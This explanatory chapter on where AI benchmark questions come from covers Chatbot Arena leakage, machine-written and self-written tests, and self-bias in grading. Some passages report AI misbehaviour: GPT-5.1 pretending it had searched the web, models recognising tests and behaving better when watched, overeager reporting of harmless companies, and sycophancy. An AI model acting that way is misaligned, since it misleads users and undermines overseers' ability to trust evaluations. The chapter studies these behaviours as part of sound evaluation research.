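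The experiment did not assign questions at random, so we cannot conclude from it that better questions would have identified the machines. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the people who tried odd tactics may simply have been better interrogators. Comparing the two groups also suggests that the type of question is only part of the explanation. Students asked more logic and mathematics questions and were harder to fool, but with one exception, they also did better than the Prolific participants when both groups used the same tactic. This may be because the human players were fellow students who knew the same slang and lunch spots.

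More time for questions did not help interrogators identify the machine either. In a later run with 15-minute conversations, the typical interrogator and player exchanged 22 messages. Interrogators still mistook GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA.

The experimenters had also anticipated some of the questions. They gave the language models prompts that included news from after the end of their training data, along with details that the human players would know, such as the pay for the study or the current psychology courses. This was fair, since a person would know last week's news. But questions about recent news were among the few that a model could not have answered from training, and the prompts made them less effective. The prompts also show that someone can prepare a system for a live question without knowing its wording.

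An interrogator can also ask a revealing question but misread the answer. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated asking from judging in *Beyond pass or fail* by having people and GPT models answer a fixed set of questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. More than 3,800 human interrogators then saw pairs of answers, one from a person and one from a model, and had to say which was which. The text did contain evidence of the source, since a simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation identified it in 98% of cases for GPT-4 and about 93% for GPT-5.

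People were much worse than GPT-5 at telling the machine's answers from the human's. On a sensitivity scale where zero is guessing, people's score for picking out the machine's answer fell from 1.36 when the machine was GPT-4 to 0.77 when it was GPT-5, and their score for picking out the human's answer fell from 1.10 to 0.27. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both when given the same task. A machine may therefore pass a Turing test as much because the judge is inattentive as because the questions are weak. However, these judgments were based on single written answers, and an interrogator in a conversation can follow up a suspicion.

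### Whether the asker already knows the answer

In Turing's specimen exchange, the player is asked to add two numbers, pauses for 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Because the wrong answer is plausible, an interrogator has to work out the sum to notice the error and ask what it suggests about the player. Turing expected the machine's best strategy to be giving the answers a person would naturally give, and a slightly wrong sum after a long pause is such an answer. In the experiments by Jones and Bergen, verdicts based on a player's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, but interrogators need the relevant knowledge themselves to notice that a player lacks it.

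Knowing the answer affects how people word a question. For SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2016, crowd workers read a paragraph from Wikipedia and wrote questions that it answered. They tended to reuse its words. Natural Questions, which Google released in 2019, used queries that people had typed into its search engine. Annotators then looked for the answer in a Wikipedia article. People had not written their queries to fit the article, and for about half of the queries the annotators found no suitable passage. TyDi QA, a Google benchmark from 2020 that covers 11 languages, used paid writers but showed them only the opening of an article and had them ask what else they wanted to know.

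In 2019, Lee, Chang and Toutanova measured the difference with systems that had to search Wikipedia for each answer. One system found passages by matching words, and another had learned to find them by meaning. On SQuAD, whose questions were written with the answer in view, the word-matching system answered 33% correctly and the learned system 20%. On Natural Questions, which came from real searchers, the word-matching system answered 27% correctly and the learned system 33%. A researcher who tested only on SQuAD would have picked the system that served real searchers worse. Part of the gap arose because SQuAD's questions came from only 536 articles, which made them poor training data for learned search. Both systems are long obsolete, but a question written by someone who can see the answer can still reveal where to find it.

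Questions asked out of genuine curiosity pose a different problem, because people are curious about the same things. In 2020, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel found that roughly a third of the test questions in Natural Questions had a close paraphrase in the benchmark's own training set. This happened because different people had typed nearly the same query, not because anyone had leaked the test questions.

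Raters on comparison websites often ask questions they cannot answer themselves, and then have to judge the replies. If the chemist's student asks for the concentration of the acid, the student may prefer a confident, well-laid-out wrong answer to a terse correct one. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, conclude that such sites seem to measure how persuasive a system is to typical users with typical queries. They offer no new experiment on this point. They are also committed sceptics who believe that general machine intelligence is mathematically impossible, but the objection holds without that claim. It applies most to factual questions and least to requests whose results the rater can test, such as a short program.

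### Can a live question be contaminated?

The argument that a system could not have learned live questions in advance rests on three claims. The rater has only just written the question, so it cannot be in the training data. Raters ask whatever they like, so nobody can predict the question and prepare the system for it. The provider does not see the question before the test, so it cannot supply the answer. If all three claims are true, a good score cannot come from recall.

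Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, is the best-known case. Anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. There is no reference answer. The site turns the votes, which it calls battles, into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

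A system with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 in three battles out of four. The method can also rank two systems that never met by comparing their results against shared opponents. Truong and colleagues say the constant supply of new prompts lowers the risk of memorisation, but warn that a fixed, public scoring rule still gives providers a reason to optimise for it.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show a Cohere model less often than its rivals. Their interest in the outcome is a reason for care, but their connection to Cohere also gave them access to the prompts the site had sent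 the company, which outsiders lack.

A live question is new to the provider when its first model receives it, but indirect leaking can carry the prompt into the training of the next model. From the number of battles each company's models took part in, Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. Companies with proprietary models received 61.4% in total, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. These are shares of model appearances, and every prompt goes to two models, so a company with a fifth of the appearances could have seen up to two-fifths of the prompts if its own models seldom met each other.

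The imbalance came partly from how often the site chose each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, whereas the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. Hosting also matters, because a company that runs its own model receives every prompt sent to it, while the developer of a model run by a third party often has to rely on published data or ask the site for a 20% sample.

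Many of the prompts were also repeats. Among 197,217 single-message conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates, peaking at 26.5% in March. Of the December prompts, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. Some are probably stock tests, such as asking how many r's there are in "strawberry". Repeated prompts don't come with an answer key, but a provider could have someone write good replies to the popular ones. Cohere saw only a sample, so a company that received more of the traffic would probably already have more of the next month's prompts.

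Raters' questions are predictable even when they are not repeated. In a released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. The mix changes over time, and the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. But gradual change favours the companies with the most recent prompts.

To test how much training on Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. All three received the same total amount of training and differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena battles. The researchers then used GPT-4o to judge each version against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site. For comparison, they also tested the versions on the exam-based benchmark MMLU.

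| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. This is good evidence that a provider can prepare for questions it has never seen if it knows what sort of people will ask them. It is not evidence of memorised answers. Most of the gain may come from learning the style of reply that suits these prompts, which is closer to practice than to contamination. Someone who wants a chatbot for the kind of questions Arena's visitors ask might even welcome this. It becomes a problem when people read the ranking as a measure of general ability. The experiment used one small model and an AI judge in place of human voters, and it cannot show what Google or OpenAI did with their prompts. Singh and colleagues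 think it likely that providers use them, but they infer this from how much is at stake for providers.

The Cohere team's most publicised finding is that the site let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model under code names and publish only the one they preferred. According to the study, Meta had 27 versions on the site at once in the run-up to the release of Llama 4 in 2025. The team identified the makers of the anonymous models mostly by asking the models who had built them. Testing more versions gives a company more user prompts and lets it benefit from luck, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the model's ability. Two identical copies of one model entered by the team scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The size of the advantage is uncertain, since the study puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for ten versions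 in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

Arena's organisers rejected much of this when the study appeared. They replied that every provider was free to submit more models, so those that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly, and that publishing scores for models the public could not use made no sense. But they accepted the criticism of uneven sampling and promised a new method for choosing which models to show. A few weeks earlier, they had also said they would tighten their rules, after it emerged that Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry was a customised version that differed from the public release. These changes can make the contest fairer between companies, but they do not stop indirect leaking.

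### Test questions taken from users' conversations

ArenaHard is a stored set of questions first asked live on the site, chosen for qualities such as difficulty and the expertise they require. Its ranking of models had a correlation of 98.6% with the ranking from human votes and took much less effort to produce. But ArenaHard lost the protection that the live site offers when its questions were published. WildBench, released in 2024, took the same approach with 1,024 tasks from more than a million logged conversations between people and chatbots.

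A provider can also build tests from the logs of its own product. In late 2025 OpenAI described a method it calls production evaluations. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, deletes the deployed model's last reply and has a new model write that reply instead. Another model then checks the new replies for misconduct, such as deceiving the user. OpenAI reported that the method revealed, before GPT-5.1's release, that the model had a habit of using its web browser to do arithmetic and then behaving as though it had searched for the answer.

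The main attraction of using real conversations is realism. Models can often tell an artificial test from ordinary use, and may behave better when they do. Real conversations contain typing errors, missing context and changes of subject that test writers seldom think to include. Testers can also see how often a fault would occur in practice, which they cannot learn from a set of deliberately nasty questions. But the realism is limited because the earlier turns contain the old model's replies, and the new model has to continue a conversation that it might have steered elsewhere. Users also learn what a chatbot can do and stop asking for what it can't, so the logs contain few of the requests that only a more capable system would attract.

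The same logs are attractive training data. OpenAI may train on conversations from consumer ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. Suppose the chemist asked ChatGPT about the titration in March, complained that the reply was wrong and received a correct one. If OpenAI trains a new model on that conversation in June and tests it on the chemist's first message in July, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model can do the chemistry. Tests for misconduct have the same problem, because a model trained on good replies to a set of conversations may behave better in those than in new ones.

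The provider can avoid this by testing only on conversations from after the training data were collected, or by setting some conversations aside before training starts. Later conversations are safer but not perfectly safe, because users repeat themselves, as they do on Arena. A careful provider would also search the training data for near-copies of each test conversation. Outsiders mostly have to trust the provider on all this, since it cannot publish its users' private messages.

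## Questions written by other AI systems

A benchmark team without paid experts or user conversations can have a language model write its questions. This section covers such synthetic questions written by a system other than the one being tested.

People usually contribute to questions written by AI systems. If the institute gives a model a chapter from a laboratory manual and asks for a titration problem, the question is synthetic even though a person wrote the chapter, and it stays synthetic if the chemist then corrects one of the volumes. A problem that the chemist writes and a model only rewords or translates counts as human-written, by the same rule as for annotators who use a chatbot. Even so, one word mistranslated by the model may leave the question with no right answer.

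### From documents to questions

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool that turns any collection of documents into a test. The program converts the documents to plain text and cuts them into passages, preferably where the subject changes. It also joins some passages at random, so a question can draw on facts from different places. A model then summarises each document.

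Several language models receive the summary and one passage at a time. Each model writes questions and answers, and copies out the words in the passage that support each answer. The program compares every copied quotation with the passage and gives it a match between 0 and 1, where 1 is an exact copy. A question with N quotations gets the average:

Score = (match₁ + match₂ + … + match_N) / N

The program keeps questions that score above 0.85. It then groups near-identical questions, keeps one from each group and gives it extra weight if the group was large.

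The quotation check detects invented quotations, but not real quotations that fail to support the answer. A model could copy the manual's sentence about 25.0 mL of acid exactly, get the concentration wrong, and still pass. Shashidhar and colleagues therefore had 20 annotators rate 2,000 of the questions, with three ratings per question. The annotators judged about 85% valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the source. These criteria concern the question more than the reference answer, so the 85% figure doesn't measure how many reference answers were right.

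Choosing which model writes the questions also involves a trade-off between validity and variety. OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest share of valid questions (96%) but the least varied set. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the most varied set, of which 81% were valid. DeepSeek V3 did well on both.

### Why the right ranking can come with the wrong scores

To test the whole method, Shashidhar and colleagues rebuilt seven subjects of MMLU from a few Wikipedia pages each, for less than $2 per subject. They gave the old and new versions to eight models, all from the Llama and Qwen families. When they averaged each model's scores over the seven subjects, both versions put the eight models in the same order, a Spearman correlation of 1.00. The formula is

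ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's places in the two rankings. Every dᵢ was zero, so ρ was 1. The scores themselves do not enter the formula, and they changed a great deal. These are the results for the best of the eight models, Qwen2.5 72B:

| Subject | Original MMLU | Machine-written version |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 93% | 77% |
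| Social science | 91% | 52% |
| World religions | 91% | 58% |
| International law | 91% | 90% |
| Nutrition | 91% | 88% |
| Anatomy | 81% | 83% |
| Virology | 56% | 65% |

Wrong reference answers can make scores incorrect while leaving the ranking correct. Suppose three models can correctly answer 90%, 80% and 70% of the questions in a field, and 30% of a test's reference answers are wrong. If the models never give the wrong answer that the test expects, they score 63%, 56% and 49%, which is the right order, but every score is far too low. Nobody has shown that this happened in the social science questions, and the original scores may be too high, since much of MMLU is online. The experiment doesn't show which column is closer to the truth. It supports using such a test to choose between models, but not to decide whether a model knows enough social science for a particular job.

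Even the ranking is less certain than a correlation of 1.00 suggests. On the machine-written version, the models in second, third and fourth place were within 0.6 points of each other. The standard errors in the paper imply an uncertainty of about one point in each average, so another batch of questions could easily have reordered them. The averages printed in the paper's table also don't match its subject scores. Averages recomputed from those scores give the reported correlation of 1.00, but the printed ones give 0.93. Across the 56 pairs of model and subject, the correlation was only 0.30.

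Shashidhar and colleagues also describe the new questions as consistently harder, but seven of the eight models did better on the new versions of anatomy and virology.

### How many questions survive human review

*You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of AI-written questions, all reviewed by people, about sarcastic and playful comments on Chinese social media. Such comments are hard to understand without the conversation around them. Annotators chose 3,200 comments with their context, and eight recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, took turns writing two multiple-choice questions about each. Of the 6,400 candidates, 6,395 were usable for the analysis. Annotators rejected questions that relied on invented details, had more than one defensible answer or could be answered without the context. They kept 68.7% unchanged, repaired 5.4% and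 rejected the remaining 26%. At that rate, an institute that skipped the review would have about 100 bad questions in a test of 400.

Repair did not always produce a good question. People correctly answered 90.8% of a random sample from the finished benchmark but only 64.1% of the repaired questions, and they agreed with each other much less on the repaired ones. The repairs may have made some questions subtler, as Hong and colleagues suggest, but some probably still have no clear answer.

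Even after human review, the difficulty of the questions depended on which model had written them. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 96% of the finished questions written by Qwen 3.5 and 31% of those written by Llama 4 Maverick. A tester could therefore change a model's score substantially by using a different model to write the questions. Hong and colleagues point out that a harder set is not necessarily better, because a question can be hard either because it tests a sharp distinction or because it is muddled.

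A smaller share of generated questions passed review in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether chatbots give different advice to people of different sex, race or age. Five crowd workers judged whether a person would plausibly ask each question and whether it suited ChatGPT, and only 82 of the 167 questions (49%) passed. They rejected a question from a hotel manager who mentioned the job and then asked about diet and sleep, because the job was irrelevant to the request. They also rejected one about how a named person would handle pressure at work, because it gave no information about the person.

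A survival rate means little without the reviewers' criteria, so these two rates do not show that one study had better question writers. Xu and colleagues wanted realistic requests and had no reference answers to check, while Hong and colleagues needed questions with a single correct reading.

### Machine-written and human-written questions side by side

A study of Icelandic tests allows a more direct comparison, because many of the tests were made in different ways for the same language. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026), three team members trained in Icelandic linguistics labeled sample questions from 12 benchmarks as valid, flawed or severely flawed.

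| Benchmark | How it was made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | People translated it and adapted it to Iceland | No severely flawed questions in the sample |
| IcelandicQA | GPT-4o wrote it from Wikipedia, people corrected it | Much better than MultiWikiQA, with some errors |
| ARC, localised version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated it | 55% valid |
| MultiWikiQA | Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote it from Wikipedia, with no correction | Less than half valid |
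| ARC, other version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated it | 20% valid |
| MMLU | Machine translation | Less than 10% valid |
| HellaSwag | Machine translation | None valid |

IcelandicQA and MultiWikiQA provide the most useful comparison for synthetic questions, because models wrote both from Wikipedia but humans corrected only IcelandicQA. Different models wrote them, so correction may not explain the whole difference between the datasets. MultiWikiQA has a question about the parents of a man called Sigurjón Nordal, based on an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal that never mentions him. The reference answer names Salvör's parents, so the question would have passed a check that the answer appears in the source.

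Translation errors can ruin a sound human-written question. In the localised version of ARC, a science test for American schoolchildren, the translator gave people Icelandic names and turned Louis Pasteur into Louis Guðmundsson, which removed the clue to the process in the question. One question in the other version is just the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. The same model translated both versions, so something else must explain the gap between 55% and 20%, possibly the instructions or later editing.

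Labels saying that people wrote or translated a test were not always reliable. The Belebele paper says that fluent experts translated its reading test, which covers 122 language variants, without machine help. In the Icelandic version, a list of countries includes the word for the bird instead of the word for Turkey, and that option is the correct answer. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that translators used a machine, much as paid annotators may draft with a chatbot. Human-written questions had faults too. In another Icelandic set, one question asks for the capital of Bolivia, and the answer given is about Kim Jong-un.

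The labellers knew which benchmarks came from machines, which could have made them judge those more harshly. They agreed only weakly on three of the translated sets, and the MMLU sample had only 28 questions. The labels also don't separate bad grammar from wrong answers, although a model may still understand an ungrammatical question. The generators all date from 2024, and newer ones probably write better Icelandic. The audit did not measure whether the faults changed the ranking of any models.

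### When models certify other models' questions

Human review is slow and expensive, so some teams have models do the checking as well. *SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers images from microscopes that can show single atoms. Its pipeline, which the paper calls fully automated, takes figures and text from research articles. Google's Gemini 3 Flash writes questions about them, checks its own work and produces the reasoning behind each answer. An "advisory model" then reviews each question against six criteria, such as scientific consistency and whether the wrong options are plausible, and requires improvements. The pipeline produced 2,703 questions, which the paper describes as doctoral level.

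This arrangement is partly circular. The test is meant to measure whether models can reason about these images, but the evidence that its answers are right comes from models reasoning about the same material. If the reviewer is weak at the subject, it will miss errors in the very questions that are meant to be hard. A reviewer that shares the question writer's misconceptions will approve wrong answers based on them.

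A good reply to this objection is that the model writing the questions has the article's text and captions, so it can write a sound question that it could not answer from the image alone. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the 18 tested models, and it got only 53% of the questions exactly right. That score is consistent with this reply, but it would also be consistent with a benchmark that has many wrong reference answers.

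The scores of unrelated models provide some independent support for the reference answers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus matched them exactly on 83% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.7 on 79%, which would be very unlikely if most of the reference answers were wrong. But the remaining disagreements could be errors in either the models' answers or the answer key. Xiao and colleagues also report 55% for GPT-5.5 and 71% for the older GPT-5.2, and the scores alone can't explain this strange result. A few specialists could resolve much of the uncertainty by working through the disputed questions.

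GAMBIT+ tests whether programs that rate translations are biased by gender, using pairs of translations that differ only in the grammatical gender of an occupation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the pairs, and a related model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, checked them and put the accuracy of the Icelandic ones at about 87%. Ingimundarson and colleagues believe the true accuracy is lower, though they have not measured it. They point out that Icelandic has few such pairs, because it uses most masculine job titles for women as well. Many of the feminine titles in the test are invented, and in one pair the two titles are identical except that one has "(fem.)" after it.

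### How the tested system could have met the question

A newly generated question can still be familiar to the tested system, most obviously when the generator repeats a public question it has memorised, such as a textbook titration problem, that the tested system also trained on. Asking the generator for questions about a supplied document makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A model that writes MMLU-style questions from Wikipedia was probably trained on both MMLU and Wikipedia. The YourBench program removes questions that resemble each other, but this step does not compare them with public benchmarks.

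New source documents protect against memorisation better than new wording does. Shashidhar and colleagues also collected 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025, later than the training data of the models they used, so those models could not have memorised answers about the events in them at the time. They then released the documents with more than 150,000 questions and answers, so later models could have been trained on them.

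A system can also gain an advantage on questions it has never seen if it was trained on the output of the model that wrote them, or if the two share training data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made smaller models by training versions of Qwen and Llama on the output of its R1 model. If R1 writes the test questions, these smaller models have already trained on its explanations and may have learned its mistakes. Suppose a test has 100 questions, ten of them with wrong reference answers, and two systems each solve 80% of the sound ones, which gives both 72 points. If one of them was trained on the question writer's output and repeats five of the ten errors, it scores 77, while the unrelated system stays at 72. The five-point lead comes from shared errors rather than ability. Using models from several families to write the questions reduces this effect, but many models have trained on text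 from the same few popular chatbots.

A provider normally receives only the questions when someone tests its hosted system. If the system writes the test, the provider also receives the source documents and reference answers. If the provider then trains its next model on this data (indirect leaking), that model could learn the whole test, including the answers. The same risk arises when a hosted model reviews the questions. An institute can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers, or reduce it with a contract that forbids the provider to keep the data.

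### Machine-written tests of behaviour

Models also write tests of how other models behave, where there is often no correct answer to look up. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, published in 2022 by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an early version. For a trait such as wanting to avoid being shut down, one model wrote statements that someone with the trait would or would not agree with, and another filtered out doubtful ones. The researchers then asked the tested model whether it agreed with each statement. They produced 154 datasets this way, and crowd workers agreed with 90–100% of the labels. They found that larger models more often repeated a user's opinions back to the user.

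The crowd workers' agreement shows that the statements described the intended traits, but not that a model's reply predicts its behavior. A model whose reply is that it would resist shutdown may not resist when it has the chance.

Newer tools therefore stage whole situations. With Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a person writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the system will report wrongdoing at a company". An auditor model then plays the user, invents the company's files and emails, and reacts to what the tested system does. A judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic tried 111 such instructions on 14 models. Some models tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets, perhaps because the staged situation resembled a familiar story.

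Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, starts from a description of one behaviour and writes a new set of scenarios on each run, so memorising particular questions is much less useful. A judge model then scores the transcripts. Anthropic compared candidate judges with human scores on 40 transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation, at 0.86. This is evidence that the scoring is sound, but it does not establish that the scenarios are realistic.

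Realism matters because models can often recognise a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The tests came from many sources, so the result does not show how well models recognise machine-written tests in particular.

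When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model had said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from the company's automated auditor. This figure includes only suspicions that the model put into words. When researchers suppressed some of the model's internal activity linked to recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The suppression may have affected the model in other ways, but the result suggests that the model behaved well partly because it noticed the test.

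A system can recognise a test scenario without having seen that particular one. Invented companies with incriminating emails in plain view are a recurring setup, and later models can learn the pattern from published transcripts. In January 2026, Anthropic added a realism check on the auditor's moves to Petri. Tests built from real conversations are less artificial, but they cannot easily supply the rare and dangerous situations that these tools are meant to test.

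## Questions written by the tested system itself

A test is self-written when the same model writes the questions and later answers them. "The same model" means the same weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Changing the instructions or letting the model reason for longer does not change the weights, so a test is still self-written if GPT-5.4 writes the questions at its high reasoning setting and answers them at its low one.

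Sometimes the questions come from a model closely related to the tested system. An earlier version of the system has different weights but was probably trained on much of the same text, and the provider may have trained the later version on questions the earlier one wrote. Different models from the same provider, such as Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, also tend to share data and training methods. A model trained on another's outputs, like the small DeepSeek models described above, may have picked up the other's phrasing and mistakes. Questions from a related model can suit the tested system for the same reasons its own questions would, presumably to a lesser degree, but hardly anyone has measured how much.

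A self-written test can be biased without any leak. Suppose a model writes a titration problem in one conversation and receives it in a new one. It has no record of the earlier conversation, and the problem appears nowhere in its training data. But the weights that made it likely to choose acetic acid, a certain wording and a certain method also produce its answer. If training left it with a faulty rule for diluted samples, the same error can turn up in both the reference answer and the test answer, and the grader will mark it correct. Secrecy would not prevent this, and a search of the training data would find nothing. (If the tester asks for the answer in the same conversation, the model can simply read the solution it has just written. That is ordinary exposure, and starting a new conversation prevents it.)

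### Measuring self-bias

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured self-bias mainly through translation. The team, from Google and ETH Zurich, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 short texts for each pair of languages. The main results cover translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, languages with relatively little training text. All three models translated every text. The model that had written a text then graded the three translations from 1 to 6, and the researchers converted the grades to ranks, with 1 as the best.

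Self-bias is a model's average place on its own test minus its average place on the other models' tests:

biasᵢ = θᵢᵢ − (sum of θᵢⱼ over the other models j) / (n − 1)

Here θᵢⱼ is the average place of model i on the test by model j, and n is the number of models. Because low places are good, a negative result means that the test favours its author. These are the average places over the four languages:

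| Who wrote and graded the test | Gemini's place | GPT's place | Claude's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.525 | 1.564 |
| GPT | 1.509 | 1.222 | 1.782 |
| Claude | 1.457 | 1.506 | 1.123 |

For Gemini, the mean of 1.509 and 1.457 is 1.483, and 1.222 − 1.483 = −0.261, or about a quarter of a place. The same sum gives −0.294 for GPT and −0.550 for Claude. Each model came first on its own test. Claude came last on both of the others, so a buyer looking for a Bemba translator would get opposite advice about Claude depending on who wrote the test. (Without ties, the three places would average 2. The averages are lower because the translations often tied.)

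To separate writing from grading, the researchers kept the models' texts but had MetricX-QE, a program built to rate translations, do the grading. They also had the models grade translations of sentences people wrote.

| Who wrote and who graded | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote, MetricX-QE graded | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| The model wrote and graded | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
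| People wrote, the model graded | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

Writing the texts alone gave a model some advantage, and grading as well increased it. Using a separate grader removed about half of Gemini's self-bias and five-sixths of Claude's, but only a fifth of GPT's. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound. In the last row, however, Gemini and GPT favoured themselves more when they graded translations of human sentences than when they did both the writing and the grading. The human sentences were different texts, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the figures do not support simply adding the two biases together.

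Comparing a system's rank on its own test with its rank on its peers' tests also makes self-bias look larger. Suppose three equally good translators each write a test that gives its author an average rank of 1.6 and the other two 2.2. On a neutral test, all three would average 2.0. Each translator's own test improves its rank by only 0.4, but the formula gives 1.6 − 2.2 = −0.6 because its rivals' tests also worsen its rank by 0.2. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the peers are biased too and that the formula measures relative self-preference. The grades from MetricX-QE are better evidence that the effect is real, since that program had no translation of its own in the contest.

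### Why a model's own texts suit it

A model that writes both a text and its reference translation may avoid sentences it cannot translate. The study found signs of this in Gemini's Bemba texts, whose translations had an error score of 8.49 when Gemini wrote only the text and 2.73 when it also wrote the reference. The difference was small for GPT and Claude. But all three models still favoured themselves on tests for which they had written no references, so avoiding hard sentences cannot be the whole explanation.

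Xu and colleagues put more weight on each model's habits of wording. They instructed the models to vary topics, styles and lengths, yet each model's Bemba and Aymara texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even on unrelated topics. The models seem to reuse a small set of phrases in these languages. They write more freely in English, and when the same models translated from English into Bemba or Aymara, no self-bias was larger than 0.15 in either direction. Gemini also showed no self-bias on Kurdish, which has more text available than the other three languages.

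The most extreme habit was repetition. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT's repeated the same run of words ten times or more. One Aymara text on mobile phones repeats a single word dozens of times, and Gemini translated it into a tidy English sentence about using phones for "various other activities". The researchers suggest that models are better at repairing their own broken texts, but the evidence for this is weak. Their percentages imply that Gemini kept the repetition when translating 47 of its own 52 broken Aymara texts, while the other models each kept it in 49. Claude wrote no broken texts and still had the largest self-bias when it graded its own test.

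The paper's remedy for self-bias is to have a model write four times as many texts as the test needs and keep the ones least like the rest. With MetricX-QE grading, self-bias went from −0.240 on the 50 most repetitive texts to −0.170 on the 50 most varied for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT, and from −0.205 to +0.045 for Claude. The paper calls Claude's improvement the more modest one, although it is the largest by these figures. The remedy helped less when the models graded their own tests. Claude's self-bias shrank only from −0.685 to −0.600, and GPT's barely changed.

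It is unclear how far these results apply outside translation from lesser-used languages. In translation from Chinese to English, all three models scored so close to the maximum that there was little room for bias. The models also wrote and graded open-ended chatbot prompts. Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias on English prompts but clear self-bias on Bemba ones (−0.385 and −0.180). GPT's self-bias was about −0.2 in both languages, so fluency does not fully explain self-bias. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may write better Bemba.

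### Wrong answers in the key

Unlike translation tests, most benchmarks have an answer key, and a model that writes its own key can make a different kind of mistake. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write questions and reference answers in mathematics and in general language understanding. They compared the results with two human-written benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's score on a test by the average score of a group of reference models. Self-bias was this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on the human-written one, so a positive number means that the model's own test favours it. For example, a model that scores 66% on its own test and 60% on the human-written one, where the reference group averages 60% on both, has a self-bias of 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10. The average self-bias was 0.103 in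 mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

They then looked for the cause by letting the model supply one ingredient of the test at a time:

| What the tested model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Only the choice of what to ask | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the reference answers to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

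The effects overlap, so their sum is greater than the total. Reference answers clearly have the largest effect. If a model writes a wrong reference answer and repeats the mistake when tested, it gets credit, while a rival that answers correctly is marked wrong. The figure in the middle row is less certain because OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered the questions, which people should have done.

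Some of the seven models did comparatively badly on AI-written tests in general. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination, which had raised those models' scores on the human-written benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. The self-bias formula subtracts those scores, so it understates the self-bias of a contaminated model.

The paper's remedy, Silencer, has several models write the test together. They pool topic ideas, reword one another's questions, and reconsider each reference answer after seeing how the other models solved the problem. A program then merges their tests, giving more weight to those that agree with the merged result. Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

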